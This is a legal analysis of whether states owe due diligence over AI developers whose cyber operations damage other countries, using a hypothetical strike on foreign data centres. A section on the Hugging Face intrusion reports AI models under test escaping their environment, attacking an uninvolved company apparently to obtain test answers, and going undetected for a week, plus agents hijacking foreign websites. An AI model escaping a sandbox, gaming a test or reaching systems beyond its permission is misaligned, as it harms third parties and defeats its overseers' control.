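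The formula's reference to rights is better read as requiring that the struck state have a right to be free from this kind of injury, whoever inflicts it. That leaves room for dispute about which injuries qualify. A home state might argue instead that only states owe each other respect for sovereignty, so a private company cannot violate a struck state's rights and there was nothing unlawful to prevent. *Corfu Channel* is a poor basis for that argument because the Court found Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines. Iran also had to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it, even though they were private people.

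### What a claimant has to show

No treaty sets out the elements of due diligence in general terms. Courts and the Commission have arrived at roughly the following list.

| Element | What the injured state must show |
|---|---|
| Territory or control | The harm came from the other state's territory, or from people or places under its power |
| Knowledge | Officials knew of the danger, or would have known with normal vigilance |
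| Seriousness | The harm, or the risk of it, was more than minor |
| Capacity | The state had lawful and practical means of influencing what happened |
| Reasonable measures | Officials did less than a careful government with those means would have done about such a risk |

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, concentrates on two of the conditions for this duty. The state must have power over the source of the risk, and it must be aware of the risk or anticipate it. The first condition is rarely in doubt when a company has its headquarters and staff in the home state.

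Most claims would depend on what the state knew or should have known. The word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* suggests actual knowledge, which the Court inferred from the evidence. In its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, the Court went further, at least for genocide, holding that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member of the Commission, takes a similar view of the duty in general. Oyarzábal argues that diligence has historically included the vigilance expected of a good government, and that technological capability increases what a state ought to know.

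The choice between the two standards affects how governments behave before anything goes wrong. If only actual knowledge counted, a government that sent evaluators into its AI companies would take on duties that a government without evaluators avoided. A "should have known" standard reduces the advantage of not looking. But it does not require governments to watch everyone, and a government that had no sign of the developer's plan could truthfully say that ordinary vigilance would not have revealed it.

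How serious the harm must be is also unsettled. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators required "serious consequence". In its 2001 work on preventing cross-border harm, the Commission used "significant", meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. According to Oyarzábal, several states argued in the climate proceedings that no minimum applies. Data centres that stop working for weeks would meet either test if lost computing counts as the relevant kind of harm.

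A state's limited capacity can excuse its failure to stop an attack. In 2005 the Court considered Uganda's complaint that Zaire, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo was then called, had tolerated rebels on its eastern border. It declined to treat Zaire's inaction as tolerance, since neither government had been able to stop the rebels in that remote and mountainous area. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to take account of each state's abilities without making the duty depend entirely on them, and to consider how international cooperation can help states that cannot meet it alone. A country that hosts a leading AI developer is unlikely to benefit much from this, because it probably has functioning courts and police, and the *Alabama* award makes it hard to plead that its laws were too weak.

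### Conduct and result

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. Under a duty of result, such as a promise to destroy a weapons stockpile by a certain date, a state that misses the result is in breach however hard it tried. Ridings describes the conduct due diligence requires as using adequate means and best possible efforts, and doing "the utmost" to obtain the result. Good intentions are not enough, and a court judges the state's conduct objectively.

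The *Pulp Mills* case shows what due diligence requires when the danger comes from a private company. Uruguay had authorised a Finnish company to build a pulp mill on the river that forms the border with Argentina. The Court held in 2010 that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. If an industrial project might cause significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that the project's environmental impact is assessed beforehand.

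Uruguay had breached its duty under a 1975 treaty to notify the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the work. Argentina's pollution claim failed because it had not proved that the mill caused harmful changes in the river, including a bloom of algae in February 2009. The Court treated its finding of the procedural breach as sufficient redress and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. So a state can breach a duty to inform or assess even if the harm its neighbour fears never occurs. But under the 2001 Articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent a particular event only if that event occurs.

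In 2001, the International Law Commission completed a separate set of 19 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They require the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or minimise the risk of it. The state should authorise the activity in advance on the basis of a risk assessment, monitor compliance, and notify and consult the states at risk. As UNIDIR notes, the state does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

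These articles would be an imperfect basis for a claim over the developer's strike. They cover lawful activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant or a dam. Sabotage is not such an activity, and the articles might not cover an outage that does no physical damage. A court could still use their list of precautions as a description of careful government and compare the home state's supervision of the developer with it.

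The Court's climate opinion is the strongest recent authority on supervising companies. Ridings stresses its conclusion that due diligence includes regulating private actors. A state may therefore be responsible if it has not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The Court also called the standard of care for the climate stringent because the threat is grave. The idea that care must increase with danger was already in the *Alabama* award, and in a 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that riskier activities require stricter diligence.

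A state that had been attacked would argue that a company capable of disabling foreign data centres requires equally strict supervision. This extension is reasonable, but no court has made it yet. The opinion was advisory, concerned the environment, and relied on decades of scientific reports that had put every government on notice. Ridings adds that neither the Court nor the law of the sea tribunal explained what a stringent standard requires that an ordinary one does not.

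### Preventing, stopping and punishing

A state's duties change as a private attack unfolds. Beforehand, it must supervise private actors and intervene if it has grounds for suspicion. Once the attack is under way, officials who know of it must use their powers to end it, or at least warn the victims, as Albania should have done. Afterwards, the state must investigate and prosecute. A state may fulfil one of these duties and breach another, so the developer's home state could be blameless for the strike but still responsible for leaving the malware running or refusing to question the people who launched it.

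The law on a state's duty to punish private offenders developed mainly through cases of injury to foreigners inside the responsible state. In 1918 a dismissed worker shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico, in front of witnesses, and the local authorities let him escape. The United States and Mexico later set up a commission to settle such claims. It held in 1925 that Mexico was liable for its own failure to pursue and prosecute the killer, but that this failure did not make it an accomplice to the murder.

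Attacks on people in another country fit this tradition less well, but there is support for extending the duty to them. In 1887, in a case against Ramon Arjona over forged notes of a Colombian bank, the US Supreme Court upheld the American law against forging foreign money. It reasoned that every government must use "due diligence" to prevent wrongs within its territory against other nations at peace with it, or against their people. The harm was purely financial, so the ruling helps a state that has lost computing capacity but no lives. But it is only modest evidence of international law because it comes from a national court.

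### One general duty, or a standard for many duties

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. On one view, *Corfu Channel* states a general duty that applies to every kind of harm to other states' rights. On another, due diligence is only a standard for judging whether a state has made enough effort to meet a more specific obligation, such as preventing pollution or genocide. Some writers treat it as a legal principle that underlies many rules without being a rule itself.

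If a general duty exists, an injured state can rely on it directly. Otherwise it has to find a specific obligation to prevent this kind of injury, and few obviously cover the sabotage of computers. Environmental rules help only if the attack damages the environment, and treaties on crime tend to require states to cooperate in investigating and extraditing suspects more than to supervise companies.

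Each view has some support. Many governments repeat the *Corfu Channel* formula in their statements on cyberspace. Ridings counts this as practice supporting a primary obligation, although states disagree about whether the formula binds them there. By the early 2000s, the prevailing view among scholars was that due diligence is a standard attached to other duties. Much of what the Court has said since fits that view, including its description of due diligence as a standard of conduct in the climate opinion. But in discussing the duty to prevent environmental harm, the Court also held that a state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act. In a notice for a lecture on the opinion, Ridings asked whether the Court had made it possible to recognise a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

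States often harm each other's interests lawfully, for instance by competing for trade, so the general duty would be far too broad if it covered every interest. Its supporters need to specify which rights trigger it, which Ridings lists as an open question. She also asks whether due diligence reintroduces fault, which the Commission left out of the general rules on state responsibility. It probably does, since a finding that officials were careless is close to a finding of negligence. That need not conflict with the 2001 Articles, because a primary rule may require fault.

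### The Commission's project

Earlier attempts to settle these questions made limited progress. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a study group that asked whether different fields shared an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). According to Oyarzábal, the association ended the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing fields.

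The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme on 30 May 2025, after Ridings (2024) proposed the topic in *La diligence due en droit international*, and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys material since the late nineteenth century and identifies questions for later work, according to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session* (2026). The Commission debated the report over five days, from 30 June to 6 July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It sent no draft text on the topic to its drafting committee, so the project has not yet produced a rule that an attacked state could cite.

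In that debate, Oyarzábal praised the report as a survey and called for a more prescriptive second one. He warned against using environmental law as a template, although it has produced the most detailed practice, because rules designed for pollution might distort the law elsewhere. He suggested separating three notions that courts and governments often merge. The duty not to allow harmful activities would be the broad foundation, prevention would be its specific form in environmental law, and due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with the duty of prevention.

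That scheme defines the standard in relation to the environment, which leaves open how to judge a failure to prevent sabotage. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was premature to decide whether due diligence is a primary obligation. He also noted that no one has drawn a clear line between the due diligence obligations of states and those of non-state actors, and that human rights bodies increasingly require states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad. The General Assembly recommended that its legal committee start debating the Commission's work on 26 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session*.

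### What a breach costs

The duty to make full reparation is harder to apply to a failure to prevent an attack, because the company caused the damage directly and the home state only failed to stop it. The home state would therefore argue that it owes little or nothing, while the injured state would claim the cost of every ruined server.

The early cases favour the injured state. Albania had to pay the full value of the destroyer that was beyond repair, as well as compensation for the other ship and the casualties, although the Court never found that it had laid the mines. Britain paid for ships that a Confederate crew had burned. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission drew on such decisions to conclude that the compensation a state owes is not normally reduced because someone else contributed to the injury. The state must compensate for all loss that is not too remote,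 except any part that can be separated out as having a different cause.

In the Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had done nothing with its considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders. Serbia was in breach whether or not its best efforts would have succeeded, but compensation required showing with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. Nobody had shown this, so the Court awarded no money and treated its declaration of the breach as satisfaction.

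The decisions can be reconciled by asking whether diligence would have prevented the loss. A timely warning would have kept the destroyers out of the minefield, and officials who acted on the evidence could have detained the *Alabama* in port, so in each case the careless state paid for the whole loss even though others had done the damage. At Srebrenica that causal link was missing. The most plausible rule is therefore that the home state owes the full cost of any damage diligence would have prevented, even if the company is more to blame, and nothing for damage that would have happened anyway.

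Suppose the outage costs one struck state 30 million dollars a day for 20 days, or 600 million in all. If officials knew of the plan a month ahead and could have seized the company's servers, the home state would owe the full 600 million. If they had no warning, but could have forced the company to restore the machines by the end of the fifth day and did nothing, it would owe 450 million for the remaining 15 days. If they did everything possible to stop the outage but then refused to prosecute, it would owe nothing for the outage but something for the refusal. In the Janes case, the commission awarded the family 12,000 dollars for the distress and indignity that Mexico's inaction had caused them.

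The hardest case is one where prompt action might have worked. If a raid on the company would have had an even chance of stopping the strike, the Srebrenica approach could leave the injured state with no compensation, because that state could not prove that the raid would have succeeded. Awarding half the loss would better reflect the uncertainty, but the Court did not consider that option in 2007.

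Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the wars there. Uganda had occupied the Ituri district and failed to restrain armed groups in it, and the Court required Uganda to show that an injury there was not the result of that failure. A state that has been attacked could argue for the same rule, because a government controls its own territory at least as firmly as an occupier does and knows far more than outsiders about what its officials could have done. The attackers' home state would reply that the Court reversed the burden because of the special duties of an occupying power. That reply is stronger under present law, although a court might still draw inferences against a government that withheld its records, much as the Court did against Albania.

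Compensation also excludes losses that are too remote. The *Alabama* arbitrators excluded the American claims for higher insurance costs and for the prolongation of the war. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators refused to compensate local businesses for trade lost because their customers had become poorer. By analogy, a state whose data centres were attacked could expect to recover the cost of repairing them and perhaps the direct losses of the hospitals that relied on them, but probably not the value of a lost lead in AI.

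The Commission is also studying compensation for wrongful acts in general. The first report, by special rapporteur Mārtiņš Paparinskis, came out in March 2026. In *Statement on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) welcomed it as a solid foundation. The Commission has asked the UN secretariat for a further study for its seventy-ninth session, which would fall in 2028.

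## Whether the duty binds in cyberspace, and what it asks of an AI developer's home state

The old cases on due diligence concerned ships, mines and fumes. Governments disagree about whether the same duty binds them when the damage travels through computer networks, and some of the states that doubt it are home to leading AI developers. The Tallinn Manual gives the fullest account of what the duty would require, and its experts regarded the duty as existing law.

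### Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual

Under Rule 6 of the second edition, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or computer infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for cyber operations that "affect the rights of, and produce serious ...". The rule covers only operations that do both, so it would exclude a private attack that caused foreign firms heavy losses without affecting any right of their state, as well as one that breached such a right with only trivial consequences. Rule 7 requires the state to take the measures feasible in the circumstances to end the operation.

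*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), a paper that draws on a Chatham House discussion among officials and scholars, reviews the experts' commentary. The experts took the words "serious adverse consequences" by analogy from environmental law, but some preferred a lower threshold, such as "significant" or "substantial" harm. They agreed that constructive knowledge is enough, so a state cannot plead ignorance of an operation it should have known about. They disagreed about what Rule 7 requires and when.

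The experts were firmer on prevention. They thought a state must act against an operation but need not prevent operations in general, so it has no duty to monitor the networks on its territory. Governments that regard the duty as binding mostly agree about monitoring. Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic reject a general duty to watch networks, in statements collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, part of a public database of governments' legal positions. But Austria and Costa Rica ask for more preparation than the experts did. Austria expects every state to have a minimum of technical infrastructure and capacity. Costa Rica's examples of diligence include cybercrime laws and a computer emergency response team, which handles serious incidents and takes calls from abroad.

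The objection to a duty to monitor is that governments would have to watch everybody's traffic, which authoritarian ones would welcome. This objection is much weaker for AI developers, because only a few companies can build the most capable models, and officials can ask one of them what cyber tools it has, and who may launch them, without reading anyone's email. The experts' reasons therefore do not count against supervising developers, although their reading of Rule 7 does not require a state to do so.

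Many governments extend the duty to states whose networks carry an operation. The African Union, Australia, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic all refer to operations that pass through a state's territory as well as those that start there. If the developer routed its strike through rented servers in a third country, that country might have seen only a few minutes of encrypted traffic. The African Union judges a state's knowledge by the information and technical means available to it, so the third country would probably not be in breach over the strike itself. It could be in breach if it left the servers running after a struck state had identified them.

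The home state could not excuse itself by pointing out that the attack came from servers abroad. The Czech position covers cyber activities under a state's jurisdiction, and the home state has power over the company wherever the company rents its servers.

### Sovereignty and the rights of the struck states

Rule 6 protects the rights of other states, so a state that suffers an outage must identify which of its rights was infringed. The obvious candidate is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual forbids states from violating each other's sovereignty by cyber means. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that a state can do this either by infringing another state's territorial integrity or by interfering with functions that belong to its government.

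Not all governments accept that sovereignty is a rule in this sense. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that a state violates the rule whenever it accesses computer systems in another state without authorisation, whatever the effects. The African Union adopted this view in 2024 on behalf of its 55 members. The Tallinn experts, Japan and most Western governments accept the rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that it does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and it relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention in matters that each state may decide for itself. The United States has avoided committing itself, saying only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

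If the home state had carried out the strike itself, France and the African Union would find a violation as soon as it entered the target's systems. The Tallinn experts would find one because the machines stopped working. On the British view, an outage without any demand might infringe no right, since it coerces nobody. The developer's threat to strike again if anyone rebuilds would change that, because it is meant to dictate another country's AI policy. A deadly strike is easier to classify as a violation. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 CCDCOE paper, reports that most NATO allies would probably treat physical damage, injury or death on another state's territory as a breach of sovereignty.

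Kurosaki argues that the states with the most AI infrastructure to protect have, paradoxically, kept the law loose to leave room for their own spying. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, yet its legal position gives them little protection from a quiet intrusion. Kurosaki expects this tension to push the law towards the African Union's view. That may happen for the theft of AI models, which leaves the original working. The developer's strike is a more ordinary case, because any government that accepts the rule would count a disabled data centre as an effect.

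The wording of some statements revives the objection that a company cannot violate a rule that binds only states. Australia's, for example, refers to an "internationally wrongful act" coming from a state's territory. France avoids the problem by asking whether the operation would have violated sovereignty if the territorial state had conducted it. Denmark and the Czech Republic expressly include private attackers. The other statements are most sensibly read as applying the French test too, because otherwise the duty would not cover the criminals and hackers governments usually have in mind when they invoke it.

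### Whether the duty is binding

In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 states agreed on voluntary, non-binding norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed its report. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. A successor group explained in 2021 that a state that is aware of such an operation, or is notified of it in good faith, is expected to take feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. This is close in substance to Rule 7, but a state that ignores a voluntary norm does not break the law by doing so.

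*Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (Kenny, 2023, International and Comparative Law Quarterly) makes the most detailed argument that the duty is not law. Kenny holds that due diligence is only a standard attached to other rules, and reads the *Corfu Channel* judgment, an apparent counter-example, as a case about the right of ships to pass through coastal waters. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* adds that Albania had conceded the Court's general formula, so nobody argued the point. In the Srebrenica judgment, the Court expressly declined to say whether there is a general duty to prevent wrongs by others.

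Kenny found no known instance of a government stopping a cyber operation because it believed the law required it to. The states with the most advanced cyber capabilities reject the duty, and even some that endorse it, such as France and the Netherlands, run offensive operations through other countries' systems. Kenny also objects that if the *Corfu Channel* formula applied to everything, states would already be bound to prevent banking collapses that hurt their neighbours and human rights abuses by their companies abroad, subjects on which they have so far accepted only non-binding commitments.

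Supporters rely mainly on government statements. The University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* counted positions from 35 states, the African Union and the European Union, and Khotcholava counted 37 states for 2026. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published statements in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. The table sorts governments by what they have said about due diligence, as reported by the Cyber Law Toolkit, *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* and Kenny.

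| View of the duty in cyberspace | Governments |
|---|---|
| Binding, including where the state should have known | Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Binding, in wording that suggests actual knowledge | Australia, Japan |
| Binding (other statements) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland |
| An expectation, with the legal question left open | Canada |
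| Not binding, or not yet | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |

Two collective statements also support the duty. The African Union's 2024 position describes due diligence as an obligation. In November 2024 the EU Council adopted a common understanding of international law in cyberspace for its 27 members, ten of which are NATO allies with no other position on record. ComplexDiscovery reports that all the allied positions in the CCDCOE study address due diligence as a standard of conduct and that most allies regard it as binding. New Zealand is in the last row of the table because of an earlier statement that it was "not yet convinced". China's position is unclear because it declared in 2021 that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security, but did not say whether the law already requires this.

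Scholars on this side have also tried to identify the underlying rule that Kenny says is missing. ELAC (2022), a research institute at Oxford, describes a patchwork of existing obligations to prevent, halt and redress cyber harm, including the *Corfu Channel* principle, the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, and duties under human rights law and the law of war. Kenny replies that the human rights and law of war duties apply only in their own fields, so the argument rests on the first two, and that both of those are being stretched. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, treats harm prevention as a general customary rule and due diligence as the effort it requires. This would help a state that has been attacked, because it could rely on serious harm without needing a settled rule on sovereignty. But of the more than 25 states that had called the duty binding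 by 2023, only Costa Rica and Norway relied on the principle of transboundary harm.

Kenny's case is strongest on state practice and weakest on the UN reports. The 2021 report says that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other", so listing something as a norm does not settle whether it is also law. New Zealand made the same point, even though it doubted the duty. Kenny's article came out in December 2023, before the African and European statements, and Kenny accepted that a growing number of endorsements might be the start of a binding rule. The better view at present is that a binding duty is forming, with wide support. A court could well recognise it, but a careful lawyer would not treat it as settled.

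Much therefore depends on which home state the attacked state is dealing with. A government that has publicly declared the duty binding, such as Germany or Japan, would find it very awkward to deny it after one of its companies had attacked. The United States and the United Kingdom could answer that they never accepted the rule, and international law generally exempts a state that consistently objected to a custom while it was forming. The United States would still find that answer awkward, because it won the *Alabama* award by demanding due diligence from Britain. Its stated policy is also that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" against it. When criminals based in Russia attacked an American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that it had "some responsibility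 to deal with this".

### What the home state would have to know, and when

Even governments that accept the duty differ on what kind of knowledge triggers it. On the narrow view, the state must actually know, typically because another state has told it. Japan treats a credible notification as enough to trigger the duty. New Zealand said that if a binding duty exists, it should require actual knowledge. Most of the statements that address the point take a wider view, under which a state is also responsible if it should have known. Both sides accept that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge. Kreuzer likewise rejects a presumption of knowledge that the state would have to rebut, but accepts that a state may have a duty to have known.

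In the developer's case, what officials know matters more than how certain they are of it. Months before the strike, they might know that the company has powerful cyber tools and strong opinions about its rivals, but that is knowledge of a risk, and the cyber statements mostly concern knowledge of an operation. Canada, for instance, expects a state to act against activity that is under way or "temporally imminent". Under that wording, general unease about a company does not trigger the duty, but an engineer's warning to the police that the strike will happen on Friday does.

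The home state may have no feasible way to act during the strike, because machines can fail within minutes. After the announcement, its duty depends on how the developer did the damage. If the developer locked the data centres' computers and holds the key, the operation is continuing, and the home state must use its powers over the company to end it. If the developer wrecked the hardware, there is nothing left to stop, so Rule 7 requires little on the Tallinn experts' reading, although the older duty to investigate and punish remains. A threat to strike again makes the rule relevant again. This is clearer on Austria's view, which expects a state to prevent violations as well as end them, than on the experts'.

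Austria's example is close to the invented case. A criminal group in state A encrypts the files of state B's foreign ministry. State B traces the attack to state A's territory but cannot say who is legally responsible. It notifies state A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that state A has violated its duty. The developer's home state would be in a worse position than state A, because the developer's announcement would make it unnecessary to trace the attack.

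A home state would have known of the developer's preparations if its spies had noticed them, but a struck state would have great difficulty proving this. Intelligence agencies sometimes watch an attack and do nothing, because acting would reveal what they can see. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* cites leaked documents that suggest states often do this.

### What AI regulation adds

Laws on advanced AI give governments information they would otherwise lack, which could make it harder for them to plead ignorance. American laws provide only a little of this information. California, Illinois and New York have each passed a law with reporting duties for developers. But *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from a Washington research institute, finds that even serious incidents may fall below the reporting thresholds. When an incident does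 qualify, the laws require little more than a summary. No federal law requires a company to report on models it uses internally or on incidents that involve them. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

These laws would probably not reveal a planned strike. Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, and managers who meant to attack their rivals would not report their plans. Disclosures under these laws can show that a company's systems have broken into other people's computers before, or that its safeguards are poor. For a struck state, the laws may be most useful as evidence that the developer's home state had the means to find out, since a government that can demand documents from a developer cannot easily claim otherwise. It would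 matter little that a report went to a California office rather than a federal one, because international law treats California's authorities as organs of the United States.

Regulation can also help the home state's defence by showing that officials took the risk seriously and had a system for dealing with it, which is most of what a duty of conduct requires. But if the government received a report describing the threat and nobody read it, that report would be close to proof that the government should have known of the threat.

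Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Whether what they learn counts as the state's knowledge depends on whom they work for. If a government evaluator sees a target list, the state is probably on legal notice immediately, even if the ministry hears of it a week later. A private evaluator's knowledge does not put the state on notice unless the contract or the law requires a report to officials. A government could insist on a reporting clause, and a state that was attacked would ask why it had not.

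The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little to what officials know. Six large technology companies agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and an auditor who answers to a company's board does not inform the government. The signing does show that the government saw a danger serious enough to bring the heads of these companies to the White House, and a state that was attacked would argue that an unenforceable promise was a weak response. The United States would reply that many governments have done less, which matters if the standard is the conduct of an average careful state.

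### The Hugging Face intrusion and foreseeable harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models with some safeguards reduced. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until about a week after the attack began. Both companies are American, so the intrusion raised no obvious claim between states. Other intrusions have crossed borders. OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring, EJIL: Talk! notes, and one later got into an Australian government site.

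After these events, if a developer's agents disable foreign data centres without anyone's order, the developer's home state can no longer call that kind of harm unforeseeable. Before the incident, Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* pointed out that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm and that the behaviour of AI agents may be hard to predict. That unpredictability is now a weaker defence. A government may be unable to predict the exact target, but it can foresee the type of accident, which is reason enough to ask about test environments, monitoring and prompt disclosure.

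The deliberate strike in the invented case is different. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that AI can carry out such an attack, and it would help to prove that officials knew this, but it gave no indication of whether a company's leaders would order one. A court deciding whether the home state should have foreseen sabotage by management would want more specific evidence, such as public threats, a recruitment drive for attackers, or staff who resigned and explained why. Covino and colleagues call the incident a "clear warning shot". It is a reason to legislate, but weak evidence that the state had notice of one company's plan to attack its rivals.

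### A duty to regulate advanced AI

Some lawyers argue that international law already obliges states to regulate advanced AI. If they are right, a home state without such regulation would be in breach before the developer did anything. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the right to life in human rights law. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off measures against grave and irreversible harm. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats posed by others. The three argue that the possible harm, human extinction, is grave enough to require regulation even though its probability is uncertain.

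Each step is open to challenge. The precautionary principle developed largely in environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours are still debated. Kenny's objection to a general duty of diligence is stronger here, because there is far less state practice on extinction than on hacking. Druzin and colleagues also say that no existing law they discuss, from the EU's AI Act to the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, deals squarely with extinction risk. They think the duty should fill this gap, but a sceptic would take the gap as evidence that states do not believe they owe such a duty. States also owe human rights duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction, and it is uncertain whether that would include patients in a foreign hospital.

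The argument also fits the invented case poorly. The developer says it struck to prevent the catastrophe that worries Druzin and colleagues. If the duty existed, it would bind the struck states too, and the home state might accuse them of having let dangerous projects run. The duty therefore does not favour the struck states in particular, though a breach by them would not make a private attack lawful or excuse the home state for tolerating one.

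A narrower duty has better support than a general obligation to regulate AI. A Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI argues that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, and to try to prevent or mitigate the harm those agents cause abroad. This applies the familiar duty to a new source of danger without relying on a theory about extinction, and it leaves governments free to choose between licences, audits and ordinary criminal law. The argument is only as strong as the case for a duty of diligence in cyberspace, but a state that has been attacked would do much better to plead this narrower duty.

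### Three home states

Suppose first that the home state had no rules for AI developers at all. On the Tallinn experts' reading, it committed no breach before the strike, because it had no duty to prevent and no knowledge of an operation. On the wider reading of Austria or Costa Rica, it needed the basic means to act, and a state with cybercrime laws, competent police and an emergency response team probably had them. No government has yet said that diligence requires a special law on AI. The home state would be more exposed after the announcement, because the *Alabama* award suggests that gaps in domestic law would not excuse it if its officials then lacked the power to enter the company's premises or shut down its systems.

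The second home state required audits and incident reports, and its regulator visited the developer twice a year but did not discover the plan. This government has the best defence. The Czech Republic says that a state is not responsible for failing to stop an attack if it took all reasonable measures. The attacked states would look for gaps between the rules and how they were applied, such as an inspector who never asked about offensive tools or a mandatory report that nobody read. If they found none, their claim over the first strike would probably fail, however bad the damage.

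In the third version an evaluator, an employee or a foreign government told officials of the plan in time, and they did nothing. Every government that regards the duty as binding would call this a breach, including those that require actual knowledge. The home state could still argue that the warning was too vague, for example that it gave only an opinion that the company was reckless, rather than describing an imminent operation with a date and a list of sites. It could also claim that it was checking the story, which might excuse a delay of two days but hardly one of two months. As the home state, the United States or the United Kingdom could deny that the duty was law, but it would be defending inaction contrary to its own stated policy.

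These differences in what officials knew would matter much less if the developer threatened a second strike. From the day of the announcement, each of the three governments would have actual knowledge of who was responsible and what the company intended. A home state that was blameless for the first attack but left the company free to carry out the second would be in the same position as the one that ignored a warning.

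## Armed attack: whether disabling computers reaches the threshold

A home state that ignored a clear warning might owe compensation, but its failure alone would not entitle a struck state to use force. Self-defence requires an armed attack, so the struck state would have to show that the loss of its computers was grave enough to be one. Lawyers can judge gravity without settling the separate dispute over whether a private company can commit an armed attack at all. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered how it would have classified an operation by armed bands if regular soldiers had carried it out. The equivalent question for the developer's strike is how it would be classified if a foreign government's own cyber unit had disabled the data centres.

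### Use of force and armed attack

Most governments read the ban on "force" in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as a ban on armed force. At the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter, Brazil proposed banning economic coercion as well, but the other delegations rejected the proposal. On this reading, an embargo is not a use of force, even if it ruins a neighbour's economy.

In 1986 the Court limited "armed attack" in Article 51 to the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects". Sending armed bands into another country could qualify, but a "mere frontier incident" would not. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support would not qualify either, although the Court thought it might still be an unlawful use of force.

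The Court has never said how much damage is enough. In 2003 it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which the United States had defended as a response to attacks on shipping. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. Two years later, a commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if soldiers died. Scholars have criticised that ruling, but it shows that a few deaths may not be enough.

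The United States has long denied any gap between the thresholds for a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, a state may defend itself against any unlawful use of force, as long as its response is necessary and proportionate. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that a gravity requirement would encourage states to make many small attacks in the hope of avoiding a forcible response. Supporters of the gap argue that minor clashes are common, and that a right to answer each one with force would turn more of them into wars. France and Germany, among others, follow the Court in recognizing the gap.

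The 2021 US statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, applies the same test to a use of force and an armed attack, based on injury, death and damage to property. An outage that harmed neither people nor hardware would probably fail it. France sets a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force, but is more willing to count operations without physical effects. Depending on an outage's consequences, either government might therefore find an armed attack where the other does not.

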